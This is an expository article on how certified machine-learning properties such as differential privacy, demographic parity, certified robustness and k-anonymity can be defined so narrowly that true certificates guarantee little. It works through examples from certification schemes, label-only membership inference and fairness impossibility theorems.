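# Certified machine-learning properties that are defined too narrowly

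## What a certificate asserts, and how a property can be copied from the system

Certifying a machine-learning system means checking it against a written property, such as privacy, fairness, robustness or accuracy, and recording the result for people who cannot check the system themselves. A certificate is a statement by an assessor, or a machine-checked proof, that a named system has a named property. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes the commercial form of certification, in which an independent third party confirms that a product, person or process meets certain precisely defined requirements. The result can carry legal weight in the European Union, where a system that meets harmonised technical standards under the 2024 AI Act is presumed to comply with the law (Galisai, 2026).

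Someone defining "private" or "robust" for a certificate can base the condition on what people want from the system, or on what the system, its training method or its test already does. In the second case, the certificate may be true but guarantee much less than its wording suggests.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, gives a hypothetical example. A system classifies photographs of painted metal parts as scratched or intact. Four-fifths of the parts are blue and one-fifth are red, and the system classifies every blue part correctly and every red part incorrectly. An assessor who samples parts at random from production will measure an accuracy of about 80% and can truthfully certify the detector as 80% accurate. The certificate is worthless to a factory that paints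 every part red, because the detector would always be wrong there. On a sample with equal numbers of red and blue parts, the same detector would have scored 50%, and a score of 80% would have guaranteed at least 60% accuracy on red parts. Both measurements are correct, but each applies only to the mix of colours sampled, and certifying the detector as "80% accurate" leaves that mix unstated.

### The parts of a certificate

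*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) represents a certification as a triple ⟨p, ToC, E⟩. p is the property. ToC is the target of certification, which may be a whole application or part of one. E is the evidence collection model, a procedure such as a set of test cases. A certification authority writes down all three, an accredited laboratory carries out E, and the authority awards the certificate if the evidence supports p for that target.

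A reader can be misled about the target, the evidence or the property. The target may be a training dataset when the reader has the finished product in mind. The evidence may be weak. Schweighofer and colleagues discuss a classifier that must exceed 90% accuracy and scores 94% on its test sample. With 100 test items, a classifier whose true accuracy is only 90% would do at least that well by luck about 12% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 200 items, the chance falls to about 3%, and the result is significant. A larger sample fixes this weakness, but it doesn't help if the property leaves out what the reader cares about.

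Proofs have the same structure. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) starts from the notation of formal verification, M ⊨ P, which means that a program or model M satisfies a property P. For machine learning, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, which adds an explicit description D of the data on which the property should hold. Logical proof replaces laboratory testing, but a person still has to write P and D.

### Requirement, specification and implementation

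The requirement is what the people relying on a system want from it, in ordinary words, such as "find the scratched parts". The specification is the formal text of the property, here "at least 80% of parts picked at random from production receive the right label". The implementation is the system as built, including its code, model, training process and data.

People who rely on a certificate rarely read the specification. They read the property's name, and the reasonable meaning of that name is what an informed person would take it to guarantee. Schweighofer and colleagues use a related idea for a narrower purpose. They argue that no written description of where a system applies can be made fully mathematical, so an auditor has to ask how an "average informed user" would understand it, much as courts in product-liability cases ask what an average consumer would expect from a label.

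Set notation shows how a system can meet the specification but not the requirement. A system's behaviour is everything it would do, for every input and with what probability. (For privacy, this has to include what the training procedure would have produced from other datasets.) Let R be the set of behaviours that meet the requirement, S the set that meet the specification, and b the behaviour of the system as built. The certificate establishes that b ∈ S, but the people relying on it want b ∈ R. The first implies the second for every system only if S ⊆ R, meaning that every behaviour that meets the specification also meets the requirement. The paint detector violates this condition because its behaviour is in S but not in R.

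The same specification can be both "narrow" and "loose", because "narrow" describes its coverage and "loose" describes the set S. A narrow property covers little of what people want, so it rules out few behaviours and leaves S large.

An implementation-derived property is one whose definition comes from what the system, its training method or its test already does. It arises when the specification's author looks at b before choosing S. In the extreme case, the author draws S around b, and the check cannot fail. If the system is good, S may still lie wholly inside R, but the check is not evidence for that, because it would have passed whether or not b was in R.

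### Differential privacy, demographic parity and certified radius

Differential privacy limits how much one unit of data can change what a procedure outputs. Wing credits the definition to work by Dwork and colleagues in 2006. A randomized procedure A, for instance a training algorithm, is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit and any set O of possible outputs,

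Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O].

The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. Someone who starts with even odds on whether a given unit was in the data can, after seeing the output, guess correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1, and more than 99.99% at ε = 10. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one unit of data (the privacy unit), which may be a record, a text sequence, a day of a person's activity, or all of one person's data. Many practical training methods satisfy a relaxed version that adds a small term, δ, to the right-hand side.

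Demographic parity is the condition that a system selects members of different groups at equal rates. Writing Ŷ = 1 for selection and G for the group, it requires

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = a] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = b].

*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) treats group fairness as something to prove about a program together with a model of the population. It gives the example of a program that answers yes for 40% of minority inputs and 70% of majority inputs. That program violates parity, and its impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. Parity requires only that groups have equal selection rates, so a lottery meets it, and a program can meet it while still using group membership. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) contrasts parity with a strictly stronger condition under which no information passes from the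 group to the outcome.

A certified radius is the size of input change within which a classifier's answer provably stays the same. The usual way to obtain one is randomized smoothing. The developer takes an ordinary classifier f and builds a second one, g, whose answer on an input x is whatever f most often answers when someone adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x. If f gives the leading answer with probability p > ½ under that noise, then g cannot change its answer for any perturbation of Euclidean length below

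r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Both *MACER* (2020) and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credit the result to Cohen and colleagues (2019). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the radius is 1.16, in the units of the input. Because p has to come from sampling, the radius holds at a chosen level of confidence and not with certainty. And an unchanging answer may be an unchanging wrong answer, which is why *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) defines being robust separately from being robustly correct.

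### How a definition comes to follow the implementation

The simplest way to copy a property from the system is to write the technique into the definition. "Robust" then means that the developer used randomized smoothing, or adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data. An inspector can check this by reading the code, with little effort and the same result each time. But what a technique achieves depends on its settings. With σ = 0.001 and p = 0.999, the formula above gives a radius of only 0.003, yet the system still meets the definition because the developer used randomized smoothing. Differential privacy, by contrast, is a condition on the probabilities of outputs, and any procedure that meets the condition qualifies.

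An author can also define a property as passing a particular test. "Private" can mean that a particular attack fails, and "free of poisoned data" can mean that a particular detector raised no alarm. Such a definition is closer to what people want than a list of techniques, because somebody has at least tried to break the system. But it does not cover attacks that the assessor did not try, and a developer who knows the attack in advance can defend against only that one.

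The last way keeps the condition but adjusts the data, population or parameter for which it has to hold. The paint detector and a differential-privacy guarantee with a very large ε are both examples. Authors sometimes point out the problem. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) certifies a model's worst-case performance over data distributions that meet a fairness constraint, and it warns practitioners that this does not imply a fair prediction for every individual.

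Scope is hard to choose well even in good faith. Wing points out a circularity in the description D. Proving something about unseen data requires assumptions about those data, and the natural assumptions are the ones used to build the model. Wing suggests two partial solutions, which are to check D with separate statistical tools or to start with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refine it from there.

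### The malware detector of Anisetti and colleagues

Anisetti and colleagues try out their scheme on a deep-learning model that detects malware from a computer's performance measurements and was trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The property is robustness against inference-time attacks, meaning that the detector should keep working when an adversary perturbs the measurements to hide malware. They certify the training data, the training process and the finished model separately, using a different definition of robustness for each.

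The training data count as robust if they contain no poisoned samples, which are examples an attacker plants to shift what the model learns. As evidence, an existing poison-removal method is adapted to flag suspicious examples. It flags none, so the data pass.

The training process counts as robust if it uses randomized smoothing and adversarial training. The evidence comes from inspecting the training code and checkpoints. The developers used neither technique, so the process fails.

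The finished model counts as robust if adversarial attacks on it fail. To test this, the assessor crafts adversarial malware samples, sends them to the detector and requires a recall (the share of malware samples it catches) above 0.95. The detector's recall is 0, meaning it classifies every adversarial sample as benign.

So the system has a positive finding for robustness even though it completely fails to resist attack. The finding about the data is accurate, but it concerns poisoning, which is an attack on training, while the property concerns attacks on a model already in use. A model can learn from clean data and still be easy to fool. The definition also specifies a particular poison detector, so strictly the laboratory has found only that the data contain no poison of the kind this detector recognizes. How much harm the finding could do depends on the form of the certificate. Anisetti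 and colleagues allow an authority either to award a separate certificate for each factor or to merge the three results by predefined rules. With separate certificates, the system would receive one for the robustness of its training data. If the results were merged, the system would fail under a rule that required all three passes but would receive a certificate under a rule that required any single pass.

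The model failed the process check because two techniques were missing, and Anisetti and colleagues think their absence explains its collapse under attack. But if the property had been defined as passing this check, it would have been just as easy to satisfy without making the model more robust. A developer who had applied both techniques with weak settings would have passed, whatever the model's recall.

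Anisetti and colleagues deliberately make the verification method part of the property. Older certification, they write, could rely on well-formalized properties such as k-anonymity or confidentiality and leave the choice of test to the evidence model. Machine learning has no commonly accepted and rigorous definitions of robustness, fairness or explainability, so a robustness property has to specify how the assessor crafts the adversarial samples. The argument is strong, because two laboratories given only the word "robust" will try different attacks and may well reach opposite verdicts, with no way to tell which is wrong. Wing makes the related point that only formalized properties can be verified, and that some desirable properties, such as transparency, may never be formalized.

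It also matters that their own scheme caught the failure. The model-level definition is tied to its test as closely as the data definition is, since it covers only the attacks the laboratory crafts. But it measures detection under attack, which is what the property is named for, while the other two definitions measure circumstances that might contribute to it. Tying a property to its test seems tolerable when the test measures the named property directly. The remaining drawback is that the certificate would still be true if a stronger attack were discovered later.

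### The same approach applied to language models

The Milan group has since extended the scheme to applications built on large language models. In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026) formally define a property as a text label attached to a graph of checks. The certification authority prepares the graph from the specifications of the target application, and the graph alone determines what the label means. They regard this tight coupling as a strength that removes ambiguity. It does so for the laboratory, but someone who sees only the label cannot tell what was checked without consulting the graph, which they are unlikely to do.

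One of their trials concerns "security". A language model writes ten deployment files, which tell a server how to run a piece of software. A file counts as secure if it limits the software's privileges, its access to the file system and the user account it runs under. The application passes if at least one of the ten files includes all three limits. It passed with Code Llama and a moderately detailed prompt, when one file included them, and with Qwen3-Coder, when all ten did. One secure file may be enough if an application generates several and keeps the best, but if it had deployed the first file Code Llama wrote each time, nine deployments in ten would have lacked at least one of the limits.

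Another trial tests "resilience to order bias". The assessors ask a model to choose the most relevant items from a list, then shuffle the list and ask again. They measure bias as one minus the share of choices common to both answers. For a 123-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral, the average bias was 0.640, so on average only 36% of the choices were common to both answers. An authority would normally set a maximum, but the scheme also allows it to set none, in which case it awards the certificate whatever the measured bias. The certificate does include the measured value.

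Applications can fail certification under this scheme. One that explained technical results to non-experts failed "readability" at all four levels of prompt detail, because its vocabulary scored above 11 against a limit of 8.99 on a difficulty scale. The value of such a certificate depends on the thresholds, which the label does not show.

### Privacy when a model returns only labels

A passing remark about privacy by Anisetti and colleagues shows how easily a test can take the place of a property. They mention attacks, now known as membership inference, that infer from a model's predictions whether a sample was in its training set. If the application returns only the predicted label, they write, the attack fails and privacy is preserved, even though nobody has added any specific protection. The attack they cite, published by Shokri and colleagues in 2017, relies on confidence scores, the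 probabilities that a model attaches to its possible answers. It uses the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so it cannot work without the scores.

Other attacks do, and they were published before the remark. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) shows how to recover much the same signal from labels alone. The attacker searches, one query at a time, for the smallest change to an example that makes the model give it a different label. Training examples tend to need larger changes, so needing a large change suggests membership. To set the threshold, the attacker trains a similar model on data whose membership is known and tunes the threshold on that model.

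The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, the attack that used confidence scores was right 88.1% of the time and the one that used only labels was right 88.0% of the time. A combination of two label-only methods reached 89.2%. In a similar experiment on another image collection, a label-only attack needed about 2,500 queries per example to match the confidence-based attack, at an estimated cost of around 25 cents.

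The label-only attack also broke MemGuard, a published defence that alters a model's confidence scores to mislead attackers but doesn't change its predicted labels. On a dataset of people's locations, MemGuard cut the accuracy of the confidence-based attack from 92.6% to 50.0%, which is chance. The label-only attack scored 89.2% with or without the defence. A certificate that defined privacy as resistance to the confidence-based attack would have been true of the defended model, but the people in the data could have learned almost nothing from it about their exposure.

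These figures do not show that every model leaks this much. Choquette-Choo and colleagues deliberately used small training sets, on which models overfit heavily, because earlier studies of membership inference had done so. Much of the attack's success comes from overfitting alone. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who calls every misclassified example a non-member scores 83.5%, and on a dataset of census records the label-only attack did no better than that rule, at 58.7%. *OSLO* (2024) adds that existing label-only attacks need many queries and identify few members when the attacker must avoid labelling non-members as members. The experiments do, however, refute the general inference from "this attack fails" to "privacy is preserved".

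Of the defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried, only differentially private training and strong regularization (a penalty that keeps a model's weights small) consistently reduced the leakage, and both lowered accuracy considerably. The differentially private models matched the accuracy of undefended ones only when ε was above 100, where the researchers say the formal guarantee is mostly meaningless. A certificate that named the property but omitted ε would still be true of those models.

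## Mathematical results: definitions that trivial systems satisfy, and limits on broader ones

A single example can prove mathematically that a definition allows true but nearly meaningless guarantees, such as differential privacy with ε above 100. A trivial satisfier is a useless or harmful system that still meets the definition. Some are only of theoretical interest because nobody would build them, but others are easy to build or arise by accident, and several accepted definitions of fairness and privacy allow that kind. Theorems also show that no useful system can meet certain broader definitions, which is the strongest argument for narrow ones.

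### Leaving out the protected attribute

Fairness through unawareness requires that a system not take a protected attribute, such as race or sex, as an input. A developer meets this condition by deleting a column from the data, and an inspector confirms it by reading the list of inputs. The condition places no limit on whom the system selects.

Other inputs can carry information about group membership. Suppose a town has 100 loan applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The north has 90 of the majority applicants and 10 of the minority applicants, and the south has the rest. A lender that approves everyone in the north and no one in the south doesn't use group membership, but it approves 90% of majority applicants and 10% of minority applicants, an impact ratio of 0.11. This practice is known as redlining and long predates machine learning.

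Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, use the term "redundant encoding" for information about a protected attribute that remains in other data, not necessarily in one obvious variable such as a postcode. They cite a study of Facebook that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own answer from the data would not have hidden it. When the input is months of browsing history, a developer may not know that the encoding exists.

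Ignoring the attribute can also make decisions worse for the group it is meant to protect. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that looks for talent by selecting economics students will miss the most talented students in the minority, even though the method works for the majority. The organisation could correct this only by taking group membership into account, which unawareness forbids.

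### Equal selection rates with unequal treatment

Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, compares outcomes instead of inputs, so the lender in the divided town fails it. Dwork and colleagues say it neutralises redundant encodings, because any proxy that produces unequal selection rates violates it. A lottery satisfies it, and so does selecting everyone or nobody. An organisation would be unlikely to adopt any of these, but it might well select carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, which also satisfies parity if the selection rates are equal.

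Suppose an employer selects 20 people from each of two groups of 100 candidates, and each group has 40 qualified members. In group A it picks 20 qualified candidates, and in group B it picks 20 people at random, of whom about 8 will be qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 40 | 40 |
| Selected | 20 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Qualified people among those selected | 20 | about 8 |
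| Share of qualified candidates selected | 50% | about 20% |
| Share of unqualified candidates selected | 0% | about 20% |

The selection rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1.0, but a qualified candidate in group A is two and a half times as likely to be hired as one in group B. The harm can also grow over time. When 12 of the 20 people hired from group B turn out to be unqualified, the employer has a record that seems to justify avoiding the group, although the two groups were equally qualified to begin with. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and describe a malicious version, in which the employer deliberately picks the wrong people, and a careless one, in which it picks at random. They also report, from a private communication, that something similar apparently happens when auditors count a firm's interviews with minority candidates but nobody checks that the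 firm invites the strongest ones.

A stricter condition, equalized odds, compares the last two rows of the table. It requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups, and that unqualified people also have the same chance in both groups. The employer fails this condition but would pass if it had chosen at random in both groups, because all four figures in those rows would be about 20%. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) makes this point about random guessing and argues for parity conditions that also take predictive performance into account, which would exclude random selection.

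A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, the predicted outcome occurs for 60% of the people who score 60%, and likewise for every other score. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that systems often meet this condition by default, when their data contain enough other features that predict the protected features. Adopting calibration as the definition of fairness would then require little change to existing practice.

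A lender can also discriminate while using calibrated scores. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 borrowers, 50 have a 90% chance of repaying and 50 have a 30% chance. The lender scores group A individually but gives everyone in group B the group's average, 60%. All these scores are calibrated. If the lender requires a score of at least 70%, half of group A receives loans and nobody in group B does. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* relates this practice to redlining and adds that someone who sees only scores and outcomes cannot detect it. An assessor would need to know what available information the lender chose not to use.

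Dwork and colleagues propose a condition on individuals: similar people should receive similar treatment. Let M(x) be the probabilities with which a system assigns outcomes to person x, and let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the task in question. The condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y,

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With a common choice of D, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of a loan. The employer's lottery in group B would violate the condition as long as d puts equally qualified people close together, whichever group they belong to.

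A system that treats everyone identically also meets this definition. Dwork and colleagues note this and use the definition only as a constraint. Among the systems that meet it, they look for the one that best serves the decision-maker's purpose. Finding the distance d is harder. They want it to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator, and they describe justifying its availability as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Robustness against changes that people would not notice requires a similar distance between images.

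The distance also determines how much protection the condition gives. If d places most members of a minority far from most of the majority, for instance because it is based on credit scores, the condition allows the system to treat the two groups very differently. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser who shows better loan terms to people with high credit scores and a hostile message to everyone else. The advertiser loses nearly all its minority customers and keeps most of the others, yet still treats similar people alike. Also requiring demographic parity would prevent this, but in their example only trivial systems satisfy both conditions, such as one that shows everyone the same advertisements with the same probabilities.

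### Subgroups and longer lists of criteria

The group conditions all depend on which groups the assessor compares. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that selects exactly the black men and the white women. With 100 people in each of the four combinations of race and sex, it selects 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, but none of the black women or white men.

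| | Men | Women | Rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Rate by gender | 50% | 50% | |

Separate audits by race and by gender both find perfect parity, even though the classifier never accepts Black women or white men. If the same proportion of people is qualified in all four race-gender groups, the classifier also has equal error rates across races and across genders.

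Developers are unlikely to build this exact rule, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfy the fairness constraint for single attributes but substantially violate it for combinations of attributes.

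The obvious repair is to check combinations of attributes. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes have 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations of values, and there are many more groups if a group can be defined by only some of the attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching a rich class of subgroups for a violation is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when no rule in the class fits the data exactly. This problem is hard in the worst case even for simple classes, so an assessor should not expect a fast method that always finds a violation. But ordinary learning heuristics often work well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used them on a dataset about communities and crime to train classifiers with approximately equal false-positive rates across all groups defined by whether a weighted sum of 18 protected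 attributes exceeds a cut-off.

An imperfect classifier cannot achieve parity for every possible subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, it is unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassified. Someone therefore has to decide which subgroups count, and the certificate can cover only those.

A similar limit applies to the list of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider criteria that compare the average of some function c of people's data X across two groups:

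E[c(X) | G = a] − E[c(X) | G = b] = 0.

For demographic parity, c(X) is 1 if the system selects the person and 0 otherwise. They prove that if the groups' data differ in any way and a system passes every test on a finite list, there is another test of the same form that it fails. Suppose, for example, that everyone in group a has a score of 50, while half of group b score 0 and half score 100. The average score is 50 in both groups, so the system passes a test that compares averages. The average squared score is 2,500 in group a and 5,000 in group b, so it fails a test that compares squares. A rule that selects everyone above 60 would select half of group b and nobody from group a. Adding the test of squares would catch this difference, but it would miss groups that match on both averages and squares and differ in other ways.

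The theorem shows that passing a sensible list of tests cannot rule out problems outside the list, at least when the data can take infinitely many values. It does not show that a system which passes treats anyone badly, because it counts every difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody would object to. Under standard assumptions about the data, Matsui Smola and Smola show that adding well-chosen tests steadily shrinks the largest difference the list could miss, though never to zero.

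### k-anonymity and shared secrets

A hospital that wants to publish patient records will remove names, but the remaining details can still identify people. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, cite an estimate that the combination of postcode, birth date and sex is unique for 87% of the US population. They call such details quasi-identifiers. A dataset is k-anonymous if each combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. The hospital can achieve this by suppressing values or generalising them, for example by replacing an exact age with a range. Somebody who knows a patient's quasi-identifiers can then narrow the search to k records at best, so the chance of picking the right one should be no more than 1/k.

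A k-anonymous release can reveal a person's diagnosis without revealing which record is theirs. Suppose five records in a 5-anonymous release describe women aged 30 to 39 in one district, and all five list the same diagnosis. A neighbour who knows that a particular woman of that age and district is in the data learns her diagnosis with certainty. A larger k would not solve this homogeneity problem if all the records in the larger group still shared the diagnosis.

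One stronger condition, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez describe the gaps that remain. If 1% of the people in a dataset have a disease, a group in which half have it is as diverse as possible, yet an observer who sees the group would raise the estimated chance that each member has the disease from 1% to 50%. A group with four different but nearly equal incomes can reveal more about its members than a group with three incomes that are far apart. Another condition, t-closeness, requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to be within a threshold t of their distribution in the whole dataset, so it protects less as t grows.

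Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez nevertheless defend k-anonymity. They argue that it gives a meaningful limit on reidentification for every k above 1, whereas differential privacy guarantees little at the large values of ε that practitioners often need to keep data useful. They recommend defining k-anonymity directly as a reidentification probability of at most 1/k, which would exclude methods that an attacker can reverse, and adding l-diversity or t-closeness to protect sensitive attributes. Their defence supports certifying that "nobody can link a record to a person with a probability above 1/k". It gives less support to certifying data as "anonymous", because the neighbour in the example learned everything she wanted without linking any record.

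### Singling out under European data-protection law

The word "anonymous" has legal force in the European Union because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not restrict the use of anonymous data. Its Recital 26 mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person but does not define it. The Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body, concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, while differential privacy "may not" remove it.

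*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) reaches nearly the opposite result by first defining the attack. An attacker sees a data release and writes a description, which can be any yes-or-no condition on a person's data and need not include a name. The description isolates someone if it matches exactly one record in the original dataset.

A ban on isolation would be impossible to meet, because an attacker can isolate people by luck without seeing any release. Among 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" matches exactly one with a probability of about 37%. In general, if a description fits a random member of the population with probability w, it isolates someone in a dataset of n people with probability

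n · w · (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹.

This probability is largest when w = 1/n and is close to zero for very specific descriptions. Cohen and Nissim use it as the baseline. A release is secure against predicate singling out if no attacker can use it to isolate someone significantly more often than the baseline for descriptions of the same specificity. ("Predicate" is the logical term for a yes-or-no condition.) The baseline depends on specificity because, if it were a flat 37%, a system that published one person's full record 20% of the time would count as preventing singling out.

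Typical k-anonymous releases fail this test. The release describes groups of about k people, and the descriptions are usually very specific, to keep the data useful. The attacker takes one group's description and adds a condition that about one person in k satisfies. For a group of five, this might be a birthday in a particular 73-day stretch of the year, if the original records contain birthdays. The combined description matches exactly one of the five with probability 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the group's description fits only one person in a million, the baseline in a dataset of 1,000 people is at most 0.1%. For large k, the attacker's success rate falls only to about 37%. Cohen and Nissim say the same result holds for l-diversity and t-closeness.

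The attack depends on the published descriptions being specific. A release with every value suppressed would be k-anonymous and safe. Cohen and Nissim expect practical methods to publish enough detail for the attack to work, but they do not measure this. Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025), in *SoK*, accurately write that a k-anonymous release "need not be" secure. Differentially private releases are always secure if ε stays bounded and δ is negligible as the dataset grows.

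Cohen and Nissim reject the argument that the Working Party's verdict is authoritative and that singling out therefore means whatever k-anonymity prevents. That reading would turn a legal requirement into an implementation-derived property. They warn that defining privacy as "the guarantee provided by particular techniques" is "doomed to fail".

Their own definition is also narrow. It assumes that records are independent random draws from a population and that the attacker knows nothing about the dataset beyond the release. Two releases can each satisfy the definition yet together reveal a person's record. In their construction, one release contains a secret key computed from part of the data, and the other contains a record encrypted with that key. They therefore present the definition as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity, which means an assessor can use it to refuse a certificate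 of anonymity but not to award one.

### Why a useful release cannot keep every secret

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a broad definition of privacy for statistical databases, under which access to the database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Many people would take "private" to mean something like this. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proved that no useful database can guarantee it.

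In her example, a person's exact height is sensitive and a database reveals the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer who has heard that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman has learned relatively little, but can work out her height after seeing the averages. This is true even if Gross is not in the database, so removing her record would not protect her.

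A simplified version of the proof needs only two yes-or-no questions. Suppose a medical study will reveal whether most patients responded to a drug. The secret is whether Ann, who is not in the study, has a certain disease. Someone who knows both answers tells the observer only whether they are the same. Before the study appears, the observer learns nothing about Ann from this, because the drug result is equally likely to be yes or no and is unrelated to her. Once the study appears, the observer can work out whether she has the disease. The general proof similarly extracts nearly random bits from what readers learn from the release and uses them to encrypt a secret. The encrypted secret is useless alone, but anyone who reads the release can decrypt it. Dwork also covers releases that add noise to their answers, as long as the answers remain approximately right.

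The theorem does not cover a database that always returns an empty answer or pure noise, and such a database meets Dalenius's condition. Dwork and Naor (2010) write in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Useful systems fail this broad definition, and only trivial ones meet it with certainty.

They also warn that the result is no reason to give up limiting disclosure, because the proof constructs a single, "arguably contrived" adversary who happens to hold exactly the right extra information. Dwork responded by replacing the absolute guarantee with a relative one. Under differential privacy, Gross's height may still be disclosed, but any disclosure is almost equally likely whether or not a given person's data are included.

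### Why fairness conditions conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that such conflicts are generally unavoidable when the groups have different base rates (here, the share of each group that reoffends).

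A small example shows the conflict. A tool gives each of 200 defendants in two groups a score of 80% or 20%, and each score exactly matches the actual rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a score of 80% | 50, of whom 40 reoffend | 20, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Defendants with a score of 20% | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
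| Non-reoffenders with the high score | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Reoffenders with the low score | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

People in group A who will not reoffend are more than three times as likely to get the high score as those in group B. The tool treats nobody differently because of their group. The gap arises because a larger share of group A falls into the high-scoring category, and one in five people in that category does not reoffend. Chouldechova argues that the differences ProPublica found likewise follow directly from applying an instrument without predictive bias to groups that reoffend at different rates.

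Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result for three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend must also have the same average score in both groups. Call these averages s₁ and s₀, and let p be a group's base rate. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

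p = p · s₁ + (1 − p) · s₀ = s₀ + p · (s₁ − s₀).

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) · (s₁ − s₀).

When the base rates differ, s₁ − s₀ must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone who reoffends must score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal. A tool can then meet them by giving everybody the same score, which gives a judge no information about any individual.

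The conflict remains even when the three conditions only have to hold approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a tool that nearly meets all three must either predict almost perfectly or be used on groups with nearly equal base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola prove related conflicts between pairs of conditions. For instance, if base rates differ, no calibrated score can have the same distribution in both groups, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. They also derive the best available compromise when the features only partly hide group membership. The further apart the base rates are, the more fairness a developer has to give up to keep the same predictive power.

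This theorem partly motivated the design of at least one certification method. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* bounds a model's error on a hypothetical population in which every group has the same base rate. The reason given in the paper is that a model can meet several fairness conditions at once on such a population. The choice is defensible because real test data may be biased, and performance on an idealised population may reveal whether a model has absorbed those biases. But a bank or court that uses the model will usually face groups with different base rates, and the certificate does not give the error rates for those groups. The certified population must also lie within a chosen distance of the training data, so the method issues no certificate if the data are too uneven for any population with equal base rates to lie that close.

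### What the impossibility results excuse

Given these theorems, a developer whose risk score is calibrated cannot reasonably be blamed for failing to balance the average scores too, if base rates differ and perfect prediction is impossible. Nor can we expect a statistics office to promise that its tables will never help anyone learn anything about another person. Both have to choose a narrower property. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend a fairness condition, and the right choice may well differ between a court and an advertiser.

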